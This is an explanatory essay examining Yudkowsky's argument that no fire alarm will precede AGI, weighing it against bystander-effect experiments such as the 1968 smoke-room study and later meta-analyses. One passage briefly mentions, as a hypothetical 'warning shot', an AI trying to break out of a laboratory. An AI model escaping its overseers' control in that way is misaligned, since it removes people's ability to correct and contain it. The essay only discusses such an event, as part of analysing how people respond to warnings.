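# Fire alarms as common-knowledge signals rather than evidence in the AGI warning argument

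## What the 2017 essay says a fire alarm does

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky begins *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) by asking what a fire alarm is for. He argues that it makes it socially safe to leave a building. Everybody hears the alarm and knows that everybody else hears it, so nobody risks looking foolish by standing up. He rejects the more obvious answer, that an alarm gives people evidence of a fire so that they can change their plans and leave. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm when there was really a fire. People still leave when they hear one, including some who would have stayed in their chairs if they had seen smoke coming under a door.

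Yudkowsky applied this account of alarms to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. He predicted that nothing would serve as a fire alarm before AGI arrived, so anyone who waited for one before working on AGI's dangers would start too late or never start.

### The author and the policy he attacked

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. His MIRI staff biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, credits him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) says he co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had tried for years, with little luck, to publicize the urgency of the matter.

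The essay appeared on MIRI's website on 13 October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The date comes from a copy preserved by Longterm Wiki. Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players of the board game Go, at greater length than any other recent AI result.

Yudkowsky was arguing against a view he said people sometimes put forward, that AGI is too far off for anyone to do productive safety work today. If the work cannot start now, he reasoned, it has to start later, and something has to mark the moment. In practice, then, the view means waiting for a future event, which its supporters have not specified, to show everyone that AGI is near and that it is all right to begin.

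Part of Yudkowsky's reply is a comparison borrowed from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which doesn't involve alarms. If astronomers picked up radio signals from space and spotted an alien ship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Someone who insisted that nothing could be done until the ship came closer should be able to produce a schedule of tasks with a starting date for each. Someone with no schedule is probably procrastinating. Yudkowsky also pointed to existing papers on technical problems that alignment researchers could already work on. His fire alarm argument is a separate objection, that the event people are waiting for will not come in the form their policy requires. This objection would hold even if there were little to do in 2017.

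### Evidence, common knowledge and permission

The argument depends on the difference between what a signal reveals about a danger and how it affects a group of people who have all noticed it.

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Yudkowsky's earlier post *What is Evidence?* explains the idea in terms of cause and effect, using the example of an untied shoelace. Light reflects off the lace and enters its owner's eye, and the owner comes to believe that the lace is untied. The light is evidence because a tied lace would have reflected a different pattern.

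The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* makes the point that only this ratio matters. An observation can be rare whether or not the hypothesis is true and still be strong evidence, provided that it is much rarer in one case than in the other. Suppose a colleague walks into a windowless office with a wet umbrella, and that this happens on 80% of rainy days and 2% of dry ones. The likelihood ratio for rain is 80 divided by 2, or 40. The ratio then acts on whatever odds a person held before:

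odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone in the office who had put the odds of rain at 1 to 4 should now put them at 10 to 1.

Shared knowledge exists when everyone in a group knows a fact, whether or not they know that the others know it. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), which calls shared knowledge "mutual knowledge", illustrates both with a class whose instructor, Peter, is running late. Each student has learned of the delay privately and may think that nobody else knows. Then one student says aloud that Peter told him he would be late again. Each student can now be sure that all the others know about the delay, and that all the others are sure of this too, even though the remark told them nothing new about Peter.

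A person has social permission to act on a danger when they can do so without expecting to look foolish or frightened. Yudkowsky's phrases for this are "socially safe" and "socially okay". For example, a passenger on a bus notices a faint smell of burning but keeps quiet because nobody else reacts. A minute later the driver pulls over and starts sniffing, and half the passengers admit they noticed the smell too. The smell is no stronger, but people can now mention it without embarrassment.

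### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the reasoning comes down to seven claims.

1. People in groups underreact to smoke.
2. The cause is fear of looking foolish, which people mistake for uncertainty about the fire.
3. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than visible smoke.
4. People respond to fire alarms anyway.
5. So an alarm works by creating common knowledge that it is socially safe to react.
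6. Every sign that AGI is near will be arguable.
7. So AGI will have no alarm, and waiting for one is a mistake.

Yudkowsky based his claim that groups underreact on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students in the experiment usually reported smoke when they were alone but usually did not when they were with other people.

Yudkowsky's explanation concerns a feeling he called wobbly. A person who sees smoke under a door and stays seated feels unsure, and will naturally put this down to doubt, thinking that there may be no fire and that getting up would waste time and effort. Yudkowsky thinks the person is worried that the others in the room see things differently, and mistakes that worry for doubt that the building is on fire. He compared this to a sports fan who shouts that the home team will win but backs down when somebody offers a bet,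 having confused the pleasure of cheering with an expectation of victory.

Yudkowsky put less weight on embarrassment in *Bystander Apathy*, an earlier post on the same line of research. It listed two main causes of inaction. One was diffusion of responsibility, in which each witness feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. The other was pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group privately doubts something but takes the others' outward calm as a sign that they do not. The post mentioned nervousness about acting in public only as a further possibility. By 2017 Yudkowsky had dropped diffusion of responsibility and treated the wish not to look panicky as the cause of pluralistic ignorance. He still held a similar view in 2025. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him as saying that "Humans have a long history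 of not wanting to sound alarmist".

Yudkowsky compares smoke with alarms to argue that people hesitate out of embarrassment. If they hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, weaker evidence should make them hesitate more. Suppose, using invented figures, that smoke under a door is 200 times as likely when there is a fire as when there is none, and that a ringing alarm is only 20 times as likely. A person who starts at odds of 1 to 100 that there is a fire should move to 2 to 1 on seeing the smoke, but only to 1 to 5 on hearing the alarm. Someone who cared only about the chance of fire would therefore be readier to leave for the smoke. Yudkowsky observes that people instead stand up for the alarm and hesitate over the smoke. The hesitation must then come from something that an alarm removes and smoke does not, which he identifies as worry about how other people will see them.

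Yudkowsky describes what a fire alarm makes common knowledge in two different ways. Near the start of the essay, he says it is the fact that there is a fire. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that none of the alarms he remembered had involved a fire, since people can't know there is a fire when there isn't one. Later, he says it is that action is now due and socially acceptable. This description fits the argument better, because people can know it is time to leave a building even if it isn't burning.

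Moving from buildings to AI, Yudkowsky claims that signs of AGI will always be arguable, because after any given breakthrough nobody will know how many more are needed. He predicts that there will be no unarguable, socially accepted sign of AGI ten, five or two years before it arrives. Only a working AGI could settle the matter for everyone, and by then it would be too late for an alarm to help.

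### Why he thought waiting was a mistake

Yudkowsky explicitly states the practical conclusion of his prediction, which is that people can either act despite their uncertainty or fail to act. He argues that those who wait will at best act when it is too late to help much, and in the average case will not act until it is essentially over. MIRI highlighted these lines when it announced the essay in an update to its readers.

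He considered what would happen if he were wrong and everyone did agree, soon enough to act, that AGI was close and that a certain response was right. A great many people would then already be making that response. Someone who had waited until that point would have missed the years when one more person could help most.

He also doubted that even a good sign would make people behave sensibly. He called the principle the law of continued failure. His example was a country where a nine-digit number, stored as plain text, is the password to each person's bank accounts and credit applications. He argued that such a country will not change its system after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to learn from the theft would never have set up the system that way. Similarly, people who consider the prospect of AGI and see no reason to prepare are unlikely to start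 reasoning well when an ambiguous warning comes.

Yudkowsky drew his last consideration from MIRI's early fundraising. People who donated one year tended to donate again the next, while people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He concluded that putting things off is a habit. He suggested that anyone who sincerely meant to work on alignment later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could for making AGI safe with something like present technology. They should then publish it, if only on Facebook, so that the thought of posting something feeble would make them try.

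### The imagined-agreement test

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky addresses readers who think AGI might have a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years but feel that this is too uncertain to act on. He gives them a way to find out which kind of hesitation they have.

A machine-learning researcher might put the chance of AGI within twenty years at 50% and consider moving into alignment research, but find the estimate too shaky to build a career on and want more evidence first. Yudkowsky would ask her to imagine a world where she still believes 50%, everyone else does too, and everyone agrees that moving into alignment research is the right and proper thing for someone like her to do given those odds. He would then ask her how the move feels in that world.

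If it feels very different, her nervousness was really about what other people believe and what they would think of her, not about whether AGI will take longer than twenty years. The chance of that is the same in both worlds. In real life, the agreement of so many other people might count as evidence and move her estimate up or down, but the exercise rules this out by fixing her estimate at 50%.

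If the move feels just as doubtful in the imagined world, then she is hesitating for some other reason, and the argument about alarms doesn't apply. She may think the work is hopeless, or that she would be bad at it.

### Smoke, panic and misbehaving machines

Yudkowsky denies that any sign of AGI's approach will give people common knowledge that the time has come to act. He says outright that he is not ruling out an equivalent of smoke under the door, although the essay's title invites that stronger reading. He treated AlphaGo as a candidate, and reported that it had changed his own mind to some degree about how far existing techniques would go. Such an event can have a likelihood ratio well above 1, which makes it good evidence that AGI is nearer than people thought.

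He also allows that a general social panic about AI could occur before AGI arrives, perhaps set off by a Hollywood film. He expects that any such panic would rest on terrible reasoning, concern relatively trivial dangers, and coincide with the real approach of AGI only by luck.

The alarm in the essay is also specifically about the arrival of AGI. Whether AI systems will do something frightening enough to make people take the risks seriously is a different question, though the two are easily confused. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, an online explainer, calls a frightening event, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, a "warning shot". Its example of a fire alarm, which involves no misbehaviour, is an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in a world where people widely agree that general human-level reasoning will follow soon after such a win. Without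 that agreement, the medal would be an impressive result but not a fire alarm. An escape from a laboratory might happen two years or thirty years before AGI, and Yudkowsky's essay does not discuss events of that kind.

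## The smoke-filled room and why people stayed seated

Yudkowsky's first two premises are that people in groups underreact to smoke, and that they do so because they fear looking foolish. Both rely on an experiment with male students at Columbia University, which Latané and Darley reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). But Latané and Darley thought the students who stayed seated did so because they had come to believe that nothing was burning, not because they feared embarrassment.

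### Six minutes in a waiting room

Latané and Darley invited students who lived on campus to an interview about life at an urban university. Each student sat in a small waiting room and began a questionnaire. Once he had finished two pages, the experimenters started blowing white "smoke" (a fine titanium dioxide powder) through a vent in the wall, in irregular puffs that continued until the session ended. Nida (2024) writes in *Bystander intervention and social psychology* that within four minutes there was enough smoke to interfere with vision and breathing.

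The experimenters watched through a one-way window to see whether anyone would leave the room and report the smoke. They ended the session if nobody had reported it within six minutes of someone first noticing it.

Twenty-four students waited alone. Ten others each waited with two actors, who looked briefly at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their questionnaires. If the student spoke to them, they answered as briefly and blandly as they could. Another 24 students waited in eight groups of three, with no actors.

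| Who was in the room | Sample | Smoke reported | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 students | 18 (75%) | 53% to 90% |
| One student and two passive actors | 10 students | 1 (10%) | 0% to 45% |
| Three students | 8 groups | 3 (38%) | 9% to 76% |

The last column shows which underlying rates are compatible with such small samples, at the usual 95% confidence level.

A student alone typically looked up, gave a slight start, hesitated, and went to the vent to sniff the smoke or put a hand in it. Then he walked out and calmly told somebody. Half of the lone students had reported the smoke within two minutes of noticing it. Nine of the ten students who sat with actors stayed put, coughing, rubbing their eyes and waving the smoke away from their papers. Across all the groups of three, one student reported the smoke in the first four minutes, and two more reported it after the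 room had become unpleasant.

Students also noticed the smoke more slowly when other people were in the room. Lone students typically saw it within five seconds, while in the other rooms the first person to see it typically took 20 seconds. Latané and Darley attributed this to manners, because people look around idly when alone but keep their eyes on their own work among strangers to avoid seeming nosy. The delay can't explain the gap in reporting, because the experimenters measured reporting time from when a student noticed the smoke.

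### What eight groups can show

Three people have three chances to produce a report, so a fair comparison has to allow for that. If each student in a group had behaved as he would have done alone, with a 25% chance of failing to report, the chance that all three would fail is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%. At least one student should have reported the smoke in 98% of groups:

1 − (1 − 0.75)³ ≈ 0.98

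The same formula can be run backwards. For 38% of groups to produce a report, each member needs only about a 15% chance of making one:

1 − (1 − 0.15)³ ≈ 0.38

Sitting with two other students seems to have cut a student's readiness to report from 75% to about 15%, close to the 10% for students who sat with actors. The 15% is only a convenient summary, because it assumes the three students acted independently, and the main point of the experiment is that they influenced each other.

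With only eight groups, the plausible range for the group rate is wide, from 9% to 76%. That implies a rate of 3% to 37% for each member. Even 37% is well below 53%, the bottom of the plausible range for students on their own, so it is safe to conclude that each student held back when he had company.

People often cite the experiment for a more startling claim, that a room with three people in it is less likely to raise the alarm than a room with one. The evidence for this is much weaker. Three of the eight groups reported the smoke, compared with 18 of the 24 students who were alone, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). Larger bodies of research bear on both claims, but the smoke experiment alone establishes only the one about individuals.

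### What the students said afterwards

An interviewer then asked each student what had gone through his mind. Those who had reported the smoke said they hadn't been sure it meant a fire, but it had looked odd enough to check. Those who had stayed were also unsure what it was, but all of them said they had ruled out a fire. They had thought of steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or smog. Two students from different groups suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all the students who had been with others said they had paid them little or no attention.

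Latané and Darley concluded that the calm of the others had changed how each student interpreted the smoke. They also considered an explanation close to Yudkowsky's, that male undergraduates might have wanted to look brave in front of each other and might have treated the smoke as a game of chicken. They rejected it because the students had said that there was no danger to endure.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, examined Yudkowsky's argument. She read Latané and Darley as favouring a hypothesis similar to his, except that in theirs people fail to see something as a possible danger when those around them are relaxed.

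The difference matters because, on Latané and Darley's account, the students were responding to evidence. To use invented figures, a student who sees the smoke might put the odds of a fire at 1 to 1 and think that a person who has seen it is three times as likely to stay calm if it is harmless as if it is dangerous. Each calm neighbour is then evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for fire, and two of them move his odds to 1 to 9. He now thinks a fire is unlikely, so when his reluctance to get up feels like doubt about whether anything is wrong, the feeling is accurate.

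Each student's mistake was to treat his neighbours' calm as their independent judgement. In the groups of three, each student looked calm partly because he was waiting to see what the other two would do. Students in that position would look much the same whether or not there was a fire, so their calm had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly have changed each observer's odds of a fire. This is pluralistic ignorance. It requires only that people keep a straight face while they make up their minds and forget that others are doing the same, so it can happen even when nobody is embarrassed about standing up.

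The interviews only weakly support this account, however. The students who said they had ruled out a fire also said that the others had hardly affected them, and the gap between 75% and 10% shows that this was wrong. If they didn't recognize the others' influence, they may not have known why they stayed seated either. After coughing over a questionnaire for six minutes, they also had a motive to find a respectable reason for staying. And Yudkowsky's theory predicts the same answers, since he thinks people experience social worry as doubt about the fire. To test the theories against each other, researchers needed to change the situation and see how people behaved.

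### What each explanation needs

Psychologists have mostly used three explanations for why people do less in an emergency when others are present. The first is social influence, in which people misread the others' calm, as Latané and Darley thought the students had done. Korte, in *Group Influences on the Helpfulness of Accident Witnesses*, describes it as a need to have other people confirm one's own view of what is going on. The second, which Yudkowsky relies on, is audience inhibition, or fear of being judged. Nida gives the example of somebody who steps out of a crowd to give CPR to an unconscious man and finds that he is drunk. The third is diffusion of responsibility, the sense that somebody else could deal with it.

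These explanations require different conditions. Someone can misread other people's calm only if they can see or hear those people. They will fear being judged only if they think others can observe them or will find out what they did. Responsibility can diffuse between people in separate rooms, as long as they know about each other. An experimenter can therefore rule out some of the explanations by controlling what people can see.

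All three could operate in the smoke room, although Latané and Darley doubted that responsibility mattered much. The smoke threatened the students themselves, and the researchers couldn't see how company would make a man feel less responsible for saving his own life. That is a good argument about fleeing, but they measured whether students reported the smoke. One report is enough for everybody, so a student could easily have left it to someone else.

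### The seizure behind the wall

The clearest evidence for diffusion of responsibility comes from an experiment in which participants could not see one another. It was inspired by the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, after which newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched and done nothing. A textbook chapter from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, notes that the stories about her neighbours' indifference proved false. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, accepted the newspaper reports and reasoned that each neighbour would have seen lit windows and known that others were watching, but not how they were reacting.

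They recruited psychology students at New York University for what they called a discussion of the personal problems of college life. Each student sat alone in a room and talked to the others over an intercom, supposedly to spare everyone embarrassment. The other voices were recordings. In one, a student said haltingly that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, choke and beg for help, and after about two minutes his microphone cut out. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the real student couldn't consult the others or find out whether they had done anything.

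The main comparison involved 52 women, each of whom believed she was the only listener, one of two, or one of five. Before the victim's microphone cut out, 85% of the sole listeners had gone for help, against 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. The average response times were 52, 93 and 166 seconds. Within six minutes every sole listener had gone for help, but only 62% of the women in the largest groups had.

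Misreading the others' calm cannot explain this, because the listeners could not see each other. Darley and Latané still thought that fear of looking foolish played a part. They described the women as caught between guilt at leaving a man to suffer and the risks of rushing in, such as looking foolish by overreacting, or spoiling the experiment. The women who never responded often had trembling hands and sweating palms when the experimenter came in, so they were not indifferent. Darley and Latané argued that the presence of other listeners made doing nothing easier to bear, and so left these women stuck between the two choices.

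On this account, embarrassment held back sole listeners and members of large groups alike, but a woman who believed that only she could help the victim felt a much stronger pull to act. Fear of embarrassment can therefore be one reason people fail to act without explaining why they act less in groups. Yudkowsky's second premise is about the difference that other people make, so supporting it takes more than evidence that embarrassment exists.

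Darley and Latané also warned against applying the result to fires, because people in a fire can usually see and influence one another.

### Seeing the others and being seen by them

Latané and Darley later designed an experiment, published in 1976, to test the explanations separately. Each participant sat in a separate room and watched on closed-circuit television as a person appeared to get a bad electric shock. Some participants thought they were the only witness. The rest knew there was another witness, and the experimenters used cameras and screens to control whether each participant could see the other witness, be seen by them, both, or neither.

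Participants helped most when they believed they were alone. They helped less when they only knew of another witness, even less when they could either see the witness or be seen, and least when they could both see and be seen. The table shows which explanations were possible in each arrangement, with the two earlier experiments for comparison.

| Situation | Sees the others | Others see them | Explanations that could apply |
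|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure experiment | No | No | Diffusion |
| Television, neither | No | No | Diffusion |
| Television, can see only | Yes | No | Diffusion, misreading |
| Television, visible only | No | Yes | Diffusion, fear of judgement |
| Television, both | Yes | Yes | All three |
| Smoke room | Yes | Yes | All three |

The most important row for Yudkowsky is the one where participants could be seen but couldn't see the other witness. They couldn't take cues from the other witness's calm face, and their responsibility was no more diluted than if nobody could see them, so the further drop in helping must have come from being on camera. This result is the best experimental support for his second premise. The neighbouring row supports Latané and Darley's account of the smoke equally well, because participants who could watch without being watched also helped less.

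A seating experiment by Darley, Teger and Lewis (1973), in *Do Groups Always Inhibit Individuals' Responses to Potential Emergencies?*, is harder for Yudkowsky to explain. Participants worked on a task alone or in pairs and heard a crash from the next room that sounded as though a workman had been hurt. Some pairs sat facing each other, and others could not see each other's faces. The pairs who sat face to face responded nearly as often as people who were alone, and much more often than the other pairs. If fear of being judged were the main problem, the face-to-face pairs should have responded least often, since each person was in full view of the other.

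The likely reason is that people flinch before they compose themselves. Someone facing their partner during the crash sees the partner jump and learns that the partner also thinks something has happened, while someone facing away turns round a moment later to find a person who looks unconcerned. Students in the smoke room also gave a visible start when they first noticed the smoke, but the others were looking at their questionnaires.

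The result could still support Yudkowsky's argument. Two people who see each other jump each know that the other was alarmed, and neither needs to worry about being the only nervous one in the room. The shared startle is both evidence of danger and social permission to react, and the seating experiment doesn't show which of these got people out of their chairs.

In a 1972 study, Clark and Word tried removing the doubt instead. Participants heard a maintenance man fall in the next room and cry out in agony. Somebody went to help every time, whether the participants were alone, in pairs or in groups of five. When Clark and Word staged a fall without the cries, people helped far less often.

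This shows that people don't have a general reluctance to get up in front of others. It doesn't settle whether misreading or embarrassment kept people seated, because nobody would mistake a scream of pain for something harmless or look silly for responding to it. It does suggest that diffusion of responsibility is fairly weak when people are together and the emergency is plain, since each of the five people could have left the job to the others. In the seizure experiment, the listeners couldn't see whether anyone else had gone to help, and some doubted what they were hearing. Of the 65 who filled in a checklist of their thoughts afterwards, 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening and 20 said they had suspected a fake.

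Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, reports that a 1981 review by Latané and Nida found that people held back more when they could see or talk to each other than when they only knew of each other. We would expect this if misreading other people's reactions and fearing their judgement add to the effect of diffusion of responsibility.

### How far fear of judgement can go alone

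A recent mathematical model shows that embarrassment could in principle produce the whole effect. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, treat stepping forward as a gamble. If nobody present disapproves, the person feels proud. If anybody disapproves, they feel shame, which hurts *x* times as much as the pride would have pleased them. Doing nothing feels neutral. Let *r* be the chance, as the person sees it, that any particular onlooker will disapprove. With *k* onlookers, the chance that at least one will disapprove is

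s = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

and the person acts only if the gamble is worth taking, which means

(1 − s) − s·x > 0

With more onlookers, it is more likely that one of them will frown, so fewer people find the gamble worthwhile. People in the model don't learn anything from each other's calm or leave the job to others.

In the smoke room, a student in a group of three has two onlookers. Ng and Clifton assume, based on experiments with money, that *x* averages 2 and varies moderately between people. For 15% of students to step forward, *s* then has to be about 40% and *r* about 23%. So each student would only have to think that each of the other two had a roughly one in four chance of disapproving. Even this modest fear would be enough to bring the group rate down to the observed 38%.

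The fit should not be taken too seriously, because the value of *r* was derived from the result it is meant to explain. The model also implies that everybody would report the smoke when alone, but a quarter of the lone students did not. Ng and Clifton intended the model mainly for situations that are socially awkward but not dangerous. Still, the model shows that a motive as petty as embarrassment could produce an effect this large.

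There is also some direct evidence that people act differently when they worry less about an audience. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* found that people who had been drinking were quicker to help in front of others. The researchers had reasoned that alcohol would reduce the inhibition that onlookers cause. But drinking may also make people pay less attention to how others are reacting, which would make them less likely to misread those reactions.

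Trained people also seem less affected by an observer. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* describes an experiment by Cramer and colleagues in which nurses and students heard someone fall from a ladder. An observer made the students, but not the nurses, less likely to help. All three explanations predict this result, because nurses have less reason to fear looking incompetent, are better at judging whether someone is hurt, and are more likely to think that helping is their job.

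An audience can even make people more helpful. A summary by the British Psychological Society describes an online experiment in which van Bommel and colleagues showed people a forum where users were asking for support. People wrote fewer replies when the forum was busy than when it was quiet. When a webcam made them conscious of being visible, they wrote more replies on the busy forum than on the quiet one. Replying to someone in distress is obviously kind, so people who care what others think have a reason to do it. In the smoke room, it was unclear whether getting up would look responsible or hysterical. Fear of judgement pushes people towards whatever they expect the audience to approve of, so it keeps them seated only if they expect approval for sitting still.

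### Was the group wrong, or the lone student?

Grace raised the more basic question of whether the group or the lone individual made the mistake in the smoke experiment. The experiment shows that people behave differently in company, but Yudkowsky's description of this as underreaction assumes that the lone students got it right. People may instead overreact when alone and judge more sensibly in company. Grace pointed out that the students who decided it wasn't really smoke were correct.

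The people who stayed seated were correct only because it was an experiment, but that doesn't settle whether people judge danger better alone or in groups. A person in a group has more information than a person alone, and if two others have seen the same thing and aren't worried, their reaction is usually worth considering. None of these experiments can show whose judgement is better calibrated in general, because each stages a single event. Testing that would require many ambiguous situations, some dangerous and some harmless, and a count of how often people in each condition responded correctly.

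It can also be reasonable for each person to do less when more people are present, as in the seizure experiment. If 85% of sole listeners, 62% of those in pairs and 31% of those in fives go for help before the microphone cuts out, the formula used earlier for the smoke groups gives the victim about an 85% chance of getting help in all three cases. The extra people almost exactly made up for each person's lower chance of acting. The victim still lost time, because Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, a sole listener would have acted about half the time, while nobody in a group of five would have acted yet.

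The smoke groups are different, because having more people in the room did not make up for each person being less likely to report the smoke. The best estimate is that a group of three students raised the alarm half as often as one student alone, but this is uncertain because there were only eight groups.

The strongest reason to think the groups were wrong is that checking would have been so easy. Suppose that walking out to tell somebody takes one minute, and that ignoring a real fire for a while carries a 1% chance of death for a student with forty years left to live. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so the student would lose an average of 210,000 minutes of life by ignoring a real fire. On these invented figures, checking is worthwhile if the chance of a fire is greater than 1 in 210,000. Two calm strangers might reasonably persuade him that a fire was unlikely, but it is hard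 to see how they could persuade him that the chance was that low while he was rubbing smoke from his eyes. His best defence would be that he was in a university building, waiting to be interviewed by people who presumably wouldn't let him come to harm.

Grace's case doesn't depend on the groups being right. She tentatively accepts that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious everywhere. But she expects this to make people act less on average when others can see them, so that concern still builds, only more slowly than it should. She thinks Yudkowsky describes something closer to paralysis.

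The two experiments differ on whether people who don't respond at first do so later. Two of the three smoke groups that reported did so late, when the smoke had become hard to bear, which looks like slow escalation. In the seizure experiment, everyone who responded did so within three minutes of the start of the fit. Darley and Latané thought that few others would have gone for help even with much more time. But the victim had fallen silent by then, while the smoke kept getting thicker. People who hesitate at first may be more likely to act later if evidence keeps accumulating than if it stops.

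### How much of the second premise is left

The television experiment gives equally good reason to think that misreading and fear of looking foolish each cause inaction. The seating experiment suggests that misreading may well be the larger cause in an ambiguous emergency. Nida, who co-wrote the 1981 review, attributes the smoke result to misreading but ranks diffusion of responsibility as the most powerful of the three processes overall.

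Embarrassment can also keep students seated indirectly. If students hide their alarm because they don't want to look panicky, their calm faces mislead everyone else. Yudkowsky's essay describes this too, with people trying to look calm while they glance at each other. A student may then be quite willing to stand up and look silly, but stay in his chair because his neighbours' calm has convinced him that the smoke is steam. His uncertainty is real, but it comes from bad evidence that other people's embarrassment produced.

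Yudkowsky claims that people mistake this fear for doubt about whether there is a fire. The students were plainly poor judges of their own motives, since they denied an influence that the experiment demonstrated. That makes his claim believable, but none of these experiments found anyone who privately thought there was a fire and mistook their fear for doubt.

This is a problem for the imagined-agreement test. The test will reveal the hesitant researcher's embarrassment if that is her only problem. But because it holds her estimate fixed at 50%, it will miss the effect of her colleagues' calm if that has already lowered her estimate from 80%. She would do better to ask why her colleagues are calm and whether any of them have examined the evidence themselves.

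## How well the bystander findings have held up

Yudkowsky wrote *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* during psychology's replication crisis, when researchers repeated many well-known experiments and failed to get the original results. He said he had read a number of replications and variations of the bystander research, and that the effect size was "blatant". He did not expect the crisis to overturn the result, but added that everything now needed a "maybe-not marker".

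The aside makes three claims without separating them: that the smoke experiment gives the same result when repeated, that people generally do less in an emergency when others are present, and that the aside's explanation for this is right. The second claim has much better support than the other two.

### Repeats of the smoke experiment

No psychologist appears to have published a close modern replication of the smoke experiment. The closest is a filmed British rerun, which Grace came across while examining Yudkowsky's argument. When she asked Dominic Abrams, the professor in the film, whether it was a re-enactment, he told her that it was a genuine experiment with real participants, but that his team never wrote it up.

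The film shows a lone participant jumping up to investigate the smoke, while participants sitting with actors stay where they are even though a smoke alarm is ringing. It doesn't show any groups made up entirely of real participants. Abrams recalled that the team had also run those, with three people at a time, and that people were always slower to respond when they weren't alone.

This is encouraging, but it is one man's memory of an experiment and includes no sample sizes or response rates. Film-makers also have a reason to keep the most striking footage.

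The missing groups of real participants matter most to Yudkowsky's argument. Grace finds it unsurprising that a person sits still beside two calm actors, because people normally share information and partly defer to each other. The actors are deceiving that person, but real participants have not been told to pretend, so if a whole group of them sits in the smoke, they have misled one another. The published evidence for that version is still the eight groups that Latané and Darley tested in 1968.

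*Responsibility, norms, and helping in an emergency* (1970), an early repeat of the seizure experiment, tested 179 students and found that the presence of others slowed down the women but not the men.

### How large the general effect is

In 1981, Latané and Nida reviewed more than 50 bystander studies with at least 6,000 participants in total. According to Barleben and O'Mahony's *Bystander Effect*, people helped more often when alone than in a group in 48 of the review's 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, compared with fewer than 53% in groups. If being in a group made no difference, and each comparison were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 40 million tries.

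Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 separate results from research from the 1960s to 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. They found an average effect of g = −0.35, where g is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations (the usual measure of how much individuals differ from one another) and the minus sign means that people helped less when others were present.

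Percentages can be roughly converted into the same unit by assuming that people's readiness to act follows a bell curve and that a person acts if their readiness is above a certain threshold. If 75% of people act when alone, the threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the average. If only 15% act in a group of three, as estimated for the smoke experiment, it is 1.04 standard deviations above the average. The presence of others has then raised the threshold by 0.67 + 1.04, or about 1.7 standard deviations.

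| Evidence | Act when alone | Act in company | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke room, with two actors | 75% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Smoke room, three students | 75% | about 15% | 1.7 |
| 1981 review | about 75% | under 53% | at least 0.6 |
| 2011 review | 75% (assumed) | about 63% | 0.35 |

"Blatant" is a fair word for the smoke experiment, where people sat coughing over their questionnaires, but not for the average bystander experiment. If 75 out of 100 people would help when alone, an effect size of 0.35 means that about 63 would help with others present. That difference is smaller, but still worth knowing about.

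The effect in the smoke room may be unusually strong, or the small samples may have exaggerated an ordinary one. If we take the least favourable end of both plausible ranges, 53% for lone students and 37% for each member of a group, the effect size shrinks to about 0.4, close to the 2011 average. Small experiments with dramatic results are also more likely to become famous, so we should expect a famous one to overstate its effect somewhat.

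The average effect of 0.35 also may not describe any particular situation well. Fischer and colleagues used a fixed-effects model, which treats all the experiments as measurements of one true effect, but they found that the effect was much weaker in some situations than in others.

Publication bias is another concern. Journals prefer positive results and researchers may never write up the rest, which could easily have made the average gap look bigger than it is. Publication bias is unlikely to have created the whole effect, because it would take 40 unpublished comparisons, all pointing the other way, to even out the 1981 count at 48 each.

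A registered report avoids this problem because the journal agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. Dolan (2026) describes one by Ryuji Oguni and colleagues in *Gratitude makes people more helpful, but it doesn’t overcome the bystander effect*. They recruited 867 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant had ten points, worth real money, and could give five of them to somebody who had none. The participant was either the only potential helper, one of three, or one of five. People gave less often as the number of potential helpers rose. Feeling grateful made them more generous overall, but the drop was nearly the same with or without it.

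The bystander effect held up in a large study that publication bias could not have affected. But the study involved no emergency, and participants chose in private, so they could not mistake other people's calm for a sign that nothing was wrong, or worry about their disapproval. Holding back was also quite sensible, because one gift was enough to help the receiver and anyone who gave a second lost points without helping further.

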